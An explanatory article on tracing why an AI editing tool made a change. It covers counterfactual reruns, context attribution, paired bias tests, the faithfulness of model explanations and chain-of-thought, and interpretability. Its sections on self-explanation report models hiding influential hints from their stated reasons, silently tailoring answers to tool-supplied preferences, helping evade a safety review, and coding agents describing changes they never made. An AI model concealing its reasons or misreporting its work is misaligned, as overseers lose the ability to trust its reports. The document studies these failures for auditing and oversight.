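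*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison possible with a sampling method called Gumbel-Max. The software gives each candidate token its own random number, drawn from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token's chance of being picked is still exactly its original probability. To simulate what would have happened without the house-style line, the software recalculates the probabilities without that line and reuses the same random numbers.

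In the invented case below, the word after "The treatment" is "reduces", "may" or "can". Their probabilities are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 with the line, and 0.16, 0.69 and 0.15 without it. The combined probability of "reduces" and "can" is therefore 0.82 with the line and 0.31 without it, which matches the 82 and 31 percent from the reruns.

| Token | Random number | Total with the line | Total without the line |
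|---|---|---|---|
| reduces | 1.2 | −0.2 + 1.2 = **1.0** | −1.8 + 1.2 = −0.6 |
| may | 0.5 | −1.7 + 0.5 = −1.2 | −0.4 + 0.5 = **0.1** |
| can | −0.3 | −3.9 − 0.3 = −4.2 | −1.9 − 0.3 = −2.2 |

The model picks "reduces" with the line and "may" without it, so on this draw the edit depended on the line. If the random number for "reduces" had been 2.2 instead of 1.2, the model would have picked "reduces" both times and the line would have made no difference. In both cases, the investigator gets a definite answer instead of a range.

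Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the random numbers when they need them, so the log doesn't have to hold a number for every token in the vocabulary. They tested the method on two small open models with 2,000 questions, changing one word of each answer and regenerating the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the random numbers than when they drew new ones.

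If the log holds only the text, an algorithm by Ravfogel and colleagues can draw sets of random numbers that would have produced that text. It then generates text again with the changed model or context, using each set in turn. The result is again a percentage rather than a single answer. The method also requires the model's probabilities for every candidate token, which only the provider has if the model is closed.

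But the definite answer depends on the sampling method. Many methods produce the same probabilities, and so behave identically in ordinary reruns, but can give different answers about what would have happened if the input had been different. In the simple method described earlier, the software draws one number between 0 and 1, and each token is assigned part of that range. If the number was 0.75 and the tokens are in the order "reduces", "may", "can", the result is "reduces" with the line and "may" without it, so the edit depended on the line. If the order is "may", "reduces", "can", the same number gives "reduces" both times, so the edit did not depend on the line.

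Across all the draws that lose "may" with the line, the share that needed it differs too:

| Sampling method | Share that needed the line |
|---|---|
| One number; order "may", "reduces", "can" | 62% |
| Gumbel-Max | 63% |
| One number; order "reduces", "may", "can" | 78% |

All three lie within the bounds of 62 to 84 percent, as they must. The reruns alone can't show which is right.

One argument for Gumbel-Max is that it doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. Another is counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome switches to another token only if that token's probability has risen relative to that of the original one. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that if there are more than two tokens, and each receives an independent random bonus from the same distribution, only the Gumbel distribution gives the right probabilities. But they chose that premise, and defend it by its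 simplicity and its long use in research on human decisions. Chatzi and colleagues accept that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), fixing the random numbers in this way also always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that the model originally produced. In the example, "reduces" has a probability of 16 percent in a fresh run without the line, but 20 percent once the investigator takes into account that the model chose "reduces" when the line was there.

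An investigator who knows which sampler the provider used could use the same one. The answer would then be true of that software, but it might depend on arbitrary details. If "the line caused the edit" is true only because "reduces" comes before "may" in a vocabulary file, few editors would find that a satisfying reason. For most purposes it seems more honest to report the bounds and add the fixed-noise answer with the name of the sampler.

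### Scoring every part of the context

So far the investigator has suspected only one sentence, but a real context can contain hundreds, and testing each with 100 runs would take a long time. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster way to search, which it calls context attribution.

ContextCite distinguishes between two things that people often mean by a "source". A source corroborates a statement if it supports it, and contributes to the statement if it led the model to write it. ContextCite looks for sources that contribute. In the running example, a line two paragraphs earlier that reads "Three trials confirmed the effect" supports "reduces" but may not have influenced the model. The house-style line may have influenced the model a great deal, even though it doesn't support any statement.

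The method divides the context into parts, usually sentences, and removes a random selection of them, so that each part has an even chance of staying in. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the software computes how probable the original answer would be in the reduced context. After a few dozen random selections, it fits a simple formula:

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

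Here p is the probability of the original answer, v_i is 1 if part i was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the weight w_i is that part's score. The logarithm on the left converts the probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, as a sum can. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets the weights of unimportant parts to zero. In one example, ContextCite needed only 32 random selections for a context of 98 sentences. So few selections are enough when only a few sentences matter to a given statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common in summaries and answers to questions.

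An investigator can also score one phrase of an output, such as "reduces" after the model has written "The treatment", which suits editing quite well. But the method needs the model's probabilities, and not every commercial interface returns them. Without them, she would have to estimate each probability by counting how often the phrase appears in repeated runs. With 32 selections and 100 runs for each, investigating one word would take 3,200 requests.

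Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests of accuracy. The first removes the k parts with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

drop = log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the top k parts)

A larger drop means the method has found parts that matter more. The second test makes new random selections of parts and adds up the scores of the parts that remain in each one. The rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities is called the linear datamodeling score.

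They applied both tests to up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise, using two small open models. They compared ContextCite with removing one part at a time, with the model's attention weights, and with gradients (how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input), and concluded that ContextCite identifies the responsible parts effectively. None of these tasks is editing. ContextCite also removes only background material and leaves the user's question in place, but in an edit the instructions themselves may have caused the change.

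### When removing things misleads

The most obvious problem is redundancy. Suppose the retrieved style guide also contains "Prefer direct statements", and either that sentence or the house-style line is nearly enough on its own to make the model remove the hedge. Removing only one of them would change almost nothing, so if the investigator tests one part at a time, she would wrongly conclude that neither caused the edit.

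Random removal does better because it sometimes takes out both at once. But the formula adds the effects of the parts, and here they don't add up. Fitted to the invented percentages below (without the logarithm, for simplicity), it gives each instruction a score of 25.5 points:

| Instructions present | "May" lost | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 82% | 94% |
| Either one | 80% | 68% |
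| Neither | 31% | 43% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 12 points, but the ranking is perfect, so the linear datamodeling score would be at its maximum. An auditor who wants to know how large an effect is, not just which parts matter most, should also look at the errors, and could add a term to the formula for the combined effect of the two instructions.

Other inputs have an effect only in combination. If the writer had never asked for a more concise sentence, the model would presumably have left it alone and kept "may" every time. On that assumption, the probability that her request was necessary is 100 percent, while the probability for the house-style line is still 62 to 84 percent. These figures add up to far more than 100 because the edit may have needed both inputs. They are not shares of blame, though people will be tempted to read them that way if a tool prints them side by side.

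Deletion can also create inputs that no real user would send. Deleting "Three trials confirmed the effect", for example, could leave "They all used the same dose" with nothing for "they" to refer to. If the request itself is deleted, the model might reply with a question about what to do. Its behaviour on such inputs is weak evidence about ordinary edits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call deletion a design choice and mention placeholders as an alternative. Both of their accuracy tests also rely on deletion, so a method can do well on them even if the shortened contexts are unnatural.

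Even a minor change in wording can alter the rest of a model's text. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who ends up alone after sacrificing everything for treasure. When they changed her name to Maeve and kept the random numbers fixed, the captain was reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from a description of her ship also changed the ending slightly. So an investigator who removes a line and sees a different edit hasn't yet shown that the line's meaning caused the difference.

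She can check this by replacing the house-style line with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as "Use British spelling throughout the document". If "may" then disappears in about 31 of 100 runs, the effect comes from the content of the house-style line. If it disappears in 60, much of the effect comes from having any instruction in that place. Testing several replacements would be better than testing one.

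### From one edit to many

Deleting a line from the input can't remove a habit the model learned in training. The habit affects every run, so rerunning a single sentence can't separate its effect from that of whatever else remains in the context. But a habit should show up as a slant across many edits, which an auditor can look for with paired texts.

In a paired test, the auditor makes two versions of each text in a large set, differing in one respect such as the author's name, and has the model edit both. In another invented example, she tests 400 hedged medical sentences, submitting each once under one name and once under another. The model removes the hedge under both names in 100 pairs, under neither in 240, only under the first name in 42, and only under the second in 18. The removal rate is therefore 6 percentage points higher under the first name (24 out of 400), with a 95 percent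 interval of about 2 to 10 points. Only the 60 pairs with different results help show whether the name had an effect. If it had none, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

Names are the easiest input to change because the text stays the same. Changing the dialect changes the words, so the auditor needs people who speak both dialects to confirm that the two versions mean the same thing. Reversing a political stance is harder still, because essays for and against a policy may differ in the quality of their evidence, and that alone would lead a good editor to treat them differently.

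Chatzi and colleagues show the benefit of pairing, though they used invented census records instead of edited texts. They had a small Llama model generate fictional people, changed each person's sex, and regenerated the rest of the record with the same random numbers. Men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing medians would have shown no difference. In the pairs, however, most incomes stayed the same or fell when a man was changed to a woman, and most stayed the same or rose when a woman was changed to a man. With another small model, changing Asian American people to Black or African American moved their occupations from science and engineering towards the humanities. The Llama sample had only 114 people, and both models date from 2024, so the method is of more lasting interest than the particular biases.

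To study editing, Abdulhai and colleagues compared two revisions of the same draft, one by the student who wrote it and one by a model. The students had revised their 86 essays before ChatGPT existed, using the same expert comments that the models later received. Their revisions provide a baseline for how much a person would change, which a simple before-and-after comparison lacks.

The models changed the essays much more than the students did. Students' revisions usually altered the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. When told to make only minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives. When given a general instruction to improve the essay, they used 37 to 54 percent more positive words and 24 to 38 percent more negative ones, while students' revisions typically changed both by under 5 percent. On a measure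 of vocabulary change from the first draft, where 0 means no change, students scored around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

This is strong evidence of a slant in style, but the evidence of a slant in stance is weaker. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the edits moved essays towards support for self-driving cars, but they base this on examples, and every essay was about the same topic. The models might favour new technology, optimistic conclusions, or whatever most of the essays already argued. Giving the models the same essays with the conclusions reversed would help to distinguish these explanations.

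The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a model. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among people who relied heavily on the model than among people without access. Access was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use the model. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, in which case some of those essays would have been neutral anyway. The same problem arises in Tian and Pearl's lawsuit example, where patients chose whether to take the drug.

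Even a well-established slant is weak evidence about why the tool changed one particular sentence. In the paired test with 400 sentences, the hedge disappeared in 35.5 percent of edits under the first name and 29.5 percent under the second. For a lost hedge picked at random from those under the first name, the probability that the name was necessary is between 17 and 100 percent. The deployer would have good reason to fix the tool, but an author with that name still couldn't tell whether she lost her "may" because of it.

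## Does the model's own explanation say why it made the change?

Asking the model for its reason takes one request, compared with 200 for testing the house-style line. Suppose the medical writer's tool shows the note "Removed hedging for concision" beside the edited sentence. The note correctly describes what changed and is easy to log, and many readers would accept it without checking further. How much it shows about the cause of the edit depends partly on when the model wrote it.

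### Before, with or after the edit

If the writer asks "Why did you remove 'may'?" after the edit is finished, the model's reply can't have influenced the edit. The model composes the reply from whatever the tool puts in the context at that point. If the tool leaves out the system prompt and the reasoning text, the model has only the request and the sentence before and after the edit, which is no more than a colleague looking over the writer's shoulder would have.

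The model writes its change note in the same response as the edit. If the note comes after the new sentence, it can't have affected that sentence. But some formats could put the note first. A model that has just written "removed hedging" will very probably remove the hedge, so the note would be one of the causes of the edit, although something else would have caused the note.

A model writes its reasoning text before the edit, and that text is part of the context for the edit. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether reasoning text affects the output. They gave three open models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had an expected item, in this case Einstein, and the expected items appeared in over 99 percent of lists. When the researchers inserted a sentence into the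 reasoning text with a reason to avoid the expected item, that figure fell to between 7 and 44 percent, depending on the model and the reason.

Hao and colleagues also asked the models why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was absurd (hatred of humans), 1 to 18 percent of the replies mentioned it. When it was plausible, the figures were 14, 35 and 71 percent for the three models. The other replies gave unrelated reasons, for instance that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The test is artificial because the models had not written the inserted sentence. Still, it shows that a later explanation can omit a reason that was in the reasoning text and changed the answer.

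### A sound reason that omits the house-style line

"Removed hedging for concision" is a sound editorial reason, since the writer asked for concision and cutting "may" shortens the sentence by one word. In the illustrative reruns, however, the model cut "may" in 82 of 100 runs with the house-style line and in 31 of 100 without it. The note includes the writer's request, which the edit presumably needed, but omits the house-style line, which made the edit much more likely.

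The omission is hard to notice because what the note does say is true. A writer who believes the note will word her next request more carefully, but the house-style line will still lead the model to remove hedges from her colleagues' documents.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness in a way that fits this case. It compares the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. The method estimates actual influence by changing concepts in the input. In the running example, the explanation implies that only the request for concision influenced the change, but the instruction to write confidently did too. On medical questions, Matton found explanations that made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer. On a test of social bias, some explanations hid the influence of the bias.

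Hidden instructions do cause unexpected behaviour in real models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model looks for odd behaviour in another model's responses, edits the prompt, and counts how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a model had invented a file name for a command because a rule in the system prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. In another case, a model had helped an employee evade a safety review, and the researchers traced this to a line telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Neither instruction was about the behaviour it produced, just as the house-style line is not about medical evidence.

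A tool that always gave the house-style line as the reason would also be wrong. By the earlier calculation, between 13 and 31 of the 82 lost hedges would have disappeared even without that line. Fully faithful notes would therefore have to give different reasons for the same edit in different runs.

### The experiments with planted hints

Researchers usually can't see what caused an answer, so they add a possible influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

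Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to models trained to reason before they answer. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning texts that left out the hint were generally longer than those that acknowledged it, so length does not indicate completeness.

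Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each kind of hint, which always pointed to the same wrong answer. If the answer changed to the one in the hint, Young counted the hint as an influence. The disclosure rate is then

disclosure rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning text acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

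Across 10,276 influenced answers the rate was 69.7 percent. It ranged from 39.7 percent for the lowest model to 89.9 percent for the highest, with no clear relation to the model's size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
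| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

(The sixth kind rearranged the answer options and influenced too few answers to compare.)

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. For the professor hint, a method that first accepted any mention of the professor gave 97.3 percent. Young got the 53.9 percent in the table by asking a judging model whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The models evidently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often justified the answer on other grounds. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition and perhaps an updated model explain the gap. So the higher figures of 2026 don't show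 that models now disclose their reasons more often. Some of the "influenced" answers may also have changed for unrelated reasons, since Young ran each question only once without a hint and even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer twice.

The gap between the reasoning text and the visible answer is larger and harder to attribute to definitions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers influenced by a hint, from 12 open models. The hint appeared only in the reasoning text in 55.4 percent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, in both in about 32 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. A user who sees only the answers would therefore see no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. Young found the same gap with a cruder keyword search, and for GPT-OSS-120B the hint appeared in 93 percent of the reasoning texts and in none of the answers.

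Young takes this as a sign that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the prompt asked for one option from a list, and a short answer to such a question is unlikely to discuss its sources. Either way, the writer using an editing tool sees the sentence and perhaps a note, but not the text most likely to mention the hidden instruction.

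### Influences that arrive through tools

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested models in conditions closer to those of an editing tool, where the prompt might contain a line about house style rather than a professor's opinion on a quiz question. They gave 15 open models questions on which opinions differ, along with signs of what the user would like to hear. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails or notes. Some stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it.

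Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference at all. They counted only questions on which the same model had taken no firm position without the sign. Two rates describe the results. CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning text records the decision. The share that follow it silently is

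UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

In an invented example, 50 of 100 answers follow the preference, and the reasoning records that decision for 20 of the 50. CFR is then 0.5 (50/100), VCR is 0.4 (20/50), and UAR is 0.3 (30/100), the share of all answers that follow the preference without a record of the decision.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The difference in VCR ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also followed the preference silently more often with tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The models recorded preferences they had to infer less often than stated ones.

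In the running example, if the model followed advice about hedging from the two retrieved pages of the journal's style guide, it would probably be less likely to mention this in its reasoning than if the writer had pasted the same advice into her request. It is harder to predict whether the model would mention the house-style line. The line is an explicit instruction, which should make a mention more likely, but it is in the system prompt, where Gema and colleagues placed no preferences.

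They did test a remedy that a deployer might try, a system prompt instruction to attribute all relevant information to its source and say how it shaped the answer. The gap between tools and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, the narrowing was hardly an improvement, because it came mainly from an increase in silent following of the user's message.

Reading the reasoning text also helped an automatic reviewer only slightly. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score transcripts for signs of tailoring. With the reasoning text included, it gave a tailored transcript a higher score than an untailored one 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Including the reasoning text raised this rate by at most two percentage points, and by no detectable amount when the preference had come through a tool.

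Reasoning text can also be about style when the model changes a claim. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what the models had learned. They call a summary "faithful" if it reports what the source says, so their main scores don't measure explanations. But they also sorted the reasoning texts for the altered summaries. In GPT-4o's most common kind of failure, the reasoning dealt with structure or style and never mentioned that the claim had changed. They separately defined a rarer and more troubling kind, in which the reasoning includes a promise to follow the source but the summary departs from it.

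Asking models to reason first didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 70B reported the unwelcome claims as written in 69.6 percent of summaries when it wasn't asked to reason first, and in 54.3 percent when it was. Many of these claims were false, so some readers may be glad the model altered them. Dropping the word "may" is a different sort of change, but a failure to disclose it would look much the same.

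### Evidence that self-explanations carry information

All of these experiments look for omissions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from what an explanation adds: if it is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The researchers gave 18 models short profiles, for example of a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. Other models then predicted the judgment on a similar profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

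NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent (invented figures), it has added 10 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 33 percent. Actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent, and every model's explanations helped on average. They also helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer.

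But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The stated principle was reasonable and fit the first answer, so only the second case showed that the model didn't follow it consistently.

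The positive result is compatible with the hint experiments because they test different changes to the input. From the note "Removed hedging for concision", a reader would correctly predict that the hedge would stay if the writer had asked only for a spelling check, but would wrongly infer that deleting the house-style line would make no difference. The same note could therefore score well or badly, depending on which changes the researchers try. The main tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* changed at most two features of each profile and planted no hidden instructions, and the paper leaves free text, such as edited prose, as an open problem.

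Training might make self-explanations better. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used tens of thousands of examples to teach models to answer questions about a model's workings. One type of question asked whether, and how, an answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were missing. The researchers obtained the correct responses by actually removing that part. For an editing tool, the equivalent would be "Would 'may' have disappeared without the house-style line?" Models generally learned to describe themselves better than other models did, even more capable ones. (Strictly, the trained copy describes the original model, which stays unchanged.)

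Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of prompt changes drawn from their investigations of real behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on planted hints not seen in training. They did less well when they had to write an explanation in their own words. The larger of two models became more accurate at naming the hint as the cause, going from 59 to 68 percent, but the smaller one didn't improve. On other behaviour, the written explanations helped weaker models make predictions but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

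The studies differ on whether a model has any special access to its own workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and Li and colleagues report an advantage for self-explanation. Karvonen and colleagues found none when they trained two small models on the same evidence about themselves and each other. The tasks differ, so all three results may be right. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the transcript, predicted the effects of prompt changes about as well as the trained models did, which may be the more useful finding for a deployer. Another model's explanation of an edit could then be as useful as the editing model's own, provided that the other model sees the system prompt.

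It is hard to train a model to explain its decisions faithfully. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on the particular model's decisions, which change during training, so researchers can't write the right answers once and reuse them. By contrast, a reason such as "for concision" is easy to reward because it sounds right for almost any shortened sentence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

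### Explanations of corrections and change notes

Research on explaining edits has mostly tested whether the explanation is correct, rather than whether it gives the model's reason for the change. *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which a system receives a learner's sentence and a corrected version, then explains each error in one sentence. Given a single example, GPT-4 produced explanations for only 60.2 percent of the errors. A two-step method, which first lists the edits and then explains them one by one, did much better. Human raters judged 93.9 percent of its German explanations and 98 percent of its Chinese ones correct.

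Those scores measure correctness but couldn't measure faithfulness in this setup, because the explaining model starts from a finished pair of sentences and may have had no part in the correction. The setup suits a learner, who wants to know the grammar rule rather than how a program made the correction. It also shows that a model can explain an edit well without any information about what caused it.

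*EXCGEC* (2024), a dataset for testing explanations of Chinese grammar corrections, calls a description "unfaithful" when it doesn't match the specific edit. An expert who reviewed 100 invalid explanations found that GPT-4 often made this mistake and often named the wrong type of error. In both cases, the explanation is incorrect. A reviewer can catch the first mistake by comparing the explanation with the diff, and the second by checking a grammar book.

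Coding agents provide the largest body of real change notes. When an agent proposes a change to a software project, it submits a pull request with a description for human reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared 23,247 of these descriptions with the code. Their program checked whether each description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language suited the task. It flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7 percent, as highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for the agent Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot.

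The true share is probably higher. On 600 examples that people had labelled, the program found only 55 percent of the misaligned descriptions, and 74 percent of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned. If these rates held for the whole collection, about 550 descriptions, or 2.4 percent, would be misaligned. This estimate is rough because the labelled examples were not a simple random sample.

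Among 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly misaligned, the most common fault, at 45.4 percent, was claiming a change that the agent had not made. Another 22 percent left out significant changes. In the running example, "Shortened the sentence" would have this second fault because it doesn't mention the stronger claim. "Removed hedging for concision" is better because it at least mentions the removed hedge. A program like this one would pass both notes because it checks files and lengths, not what the words mean.

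Gong and colleagues measured whether descriptions were accurate, but a description can list every change accurately without revealing which instruction led to it. Reviewers accepted 28.3 percent of the requests flagged for poor descriptions and 80 percent of the others, which suggests that poor descriptions often accompany work that people reject.

### What reasoning text reaches the log

Anyone who runs an open model can store every token it produces, including its reasoning text. Customers of a closed model usually can't, and Hao and colleagues excluded closed models from their experiments because the models' reasoning isn't publicly accessible. A provider that doesn't release the full text can send a summary, an encrypted block or nothing, so the evidence in the deployer's log depends on what the provider sends.

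A summary of the model's reasoning can leave out details. If the reasoning mentioned the house-style line and the summary doesn't, an auditor could conclude that the line played no part. An encrypted block avoids this problem, but the deployer can't read it. It may still be worth storing, because it could help in a dispute if the provider kept the key and agreed to decrypt it. The deployer should label which form the log holds, because an auditor who mistakes a summary for the full text will give too much weight to what is missing.

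Full reasoning text is also an incomplete record of causes, since it didn't mention the hint in 11.8 percent of influenced answers. It can still be useful, because it may omit a minor influence but reveal a serious problem. Researchers call reasoning text monitorable if a reader can use it to detect what they need to know about the model's behaviour. Monitorability can get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than before. A deployer that relies on reasoning text should therefore test it again after changing models, for example by planting an instruction in the system prompt and counting how often the reasoning mentions it.

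### Using a stated reason

A stated reason is most useful when it points to something a reviewer can check. An editor who reads "Removed hedging for concision" learns that the certainty of a medical claim has changed. She can look up the evidence for the treatment and decide whether "reduces" is justified. She can also reject the reason, because saving one word doesn't justify overstating a result. She can do both without believing that concision caused the edit.

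The tool can make the model's explanation easier to check by asking for a description of the change before asking for a motive. Suppose the model writes "'may reduce' became 'reduces'; the claim is now more certain". Software can check the change in wording against the diff, and a person can judge in a few seconds whether the claim is more certain. If the tool also records a motive, it should be labelled "reason stated by the model" in the log, with the time and the name of the model that wrote it.

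An investigator should treat the model's stated motive as a hypothesis and test it with counterfactual reruns. If concision was the whole reason, removing the house-style line should change little, but the earlier reruns contradict this. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, at one to two dollars. The investigator should look for possible causes in the full recorded context, because the model's note would never have led her to the house-style line.

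## Can the reason be found inside the model?

The reruns showed that the house-style line in the system prompt made the model much more likely to drop "may", but not how it had that effect. They also couldn't isolate a habit from training, because such a habit can't be removed by deleting a line from the prompt. Interpretability researchers look for explanations in the calculations a model performs while it writes. Their best-known examples involve rhymes, sums and quiz answers rather than edits, so any internal explanation of why the model dropped "may" is hypothetical for now.

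### What an internal explanation would look like

A model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token is represented by a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model uses the final list to score possible next tokens. Individual activations mean little on their own because each one helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that match something a person can recognise, such as a word, a topic or a plan.

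Suppose the model has just written "The treatment" and three features are active. Each has a strength, and a weight for how far it pushes the score of "reduces" above the score of "may". Multiplying the two gives its contribution (all figures are invented):

| Feature | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hedging | 2.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Be brief | 1.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| The source is uncertain | 2.5 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
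| Everything else | | | +0.6 |
| Total | | | +1.5 |

At temperature 1, a lead of 1.5 makes "reduces" about 4.5 times as probable as "may" (e^1.5). If a researcher switches off the "avoid hedging" feature, the lead falls to −1.5 and "may" becomes about 4.5 times as probable as "reduces". That would be good evidence that the feature helped to remove the hedge. To attribute the edit to the house-style line, the researcher would also have to trace a path from that line's words to the feature.

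### How researchers build an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

The researchers first build a replacement model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a processing part, which works on each token separately. The researchers train a substitute for the processing parts, made of 30 million features. They train it to match the original's outputs with few active features, and on average about 235 are active per token. They label a feature, for example "Texas", by reading the texts that activate it.

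For a particular prompt, they then correct the replacement model by adding "error nodes" for everything the features got wrong, and they keep the attention exactly as it was in the original run. The influence of one feature on another is now strength multiplied by weight, as in the table. Together, these influences form an attribution graph, which leads from the words of the prompt through the features to the next token.

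Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph to the parts that most affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth, which reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. They then group related features by hand. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the pruned graph had one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

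The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original one. The researchers test it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

These interventions can be much stronger than the model's natural activations. To suppress features, Lindsey and colleagues set them to a negative multiple of their natural value. In an experiment that made the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, they activated the synonym features at six times their natural strength, though about four times was enough to change the output. These tests show that a feature can change a word, but they are weaker evidence that the feature did so at its natural strength.

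### A planned rhyme and a sum

Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Although the model writes one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line, and they affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 percent of the time.

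The researchers found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some of the words.

If something similar happens in editing, the loss of "may" could be largely determined before the model writes "The". A researcher who examined only the step that produced "reduces" could then miss the earlier computation that led to the change.

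The other well-known case is the sum 36 + 59. One group of features estimated the answer at around 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features.

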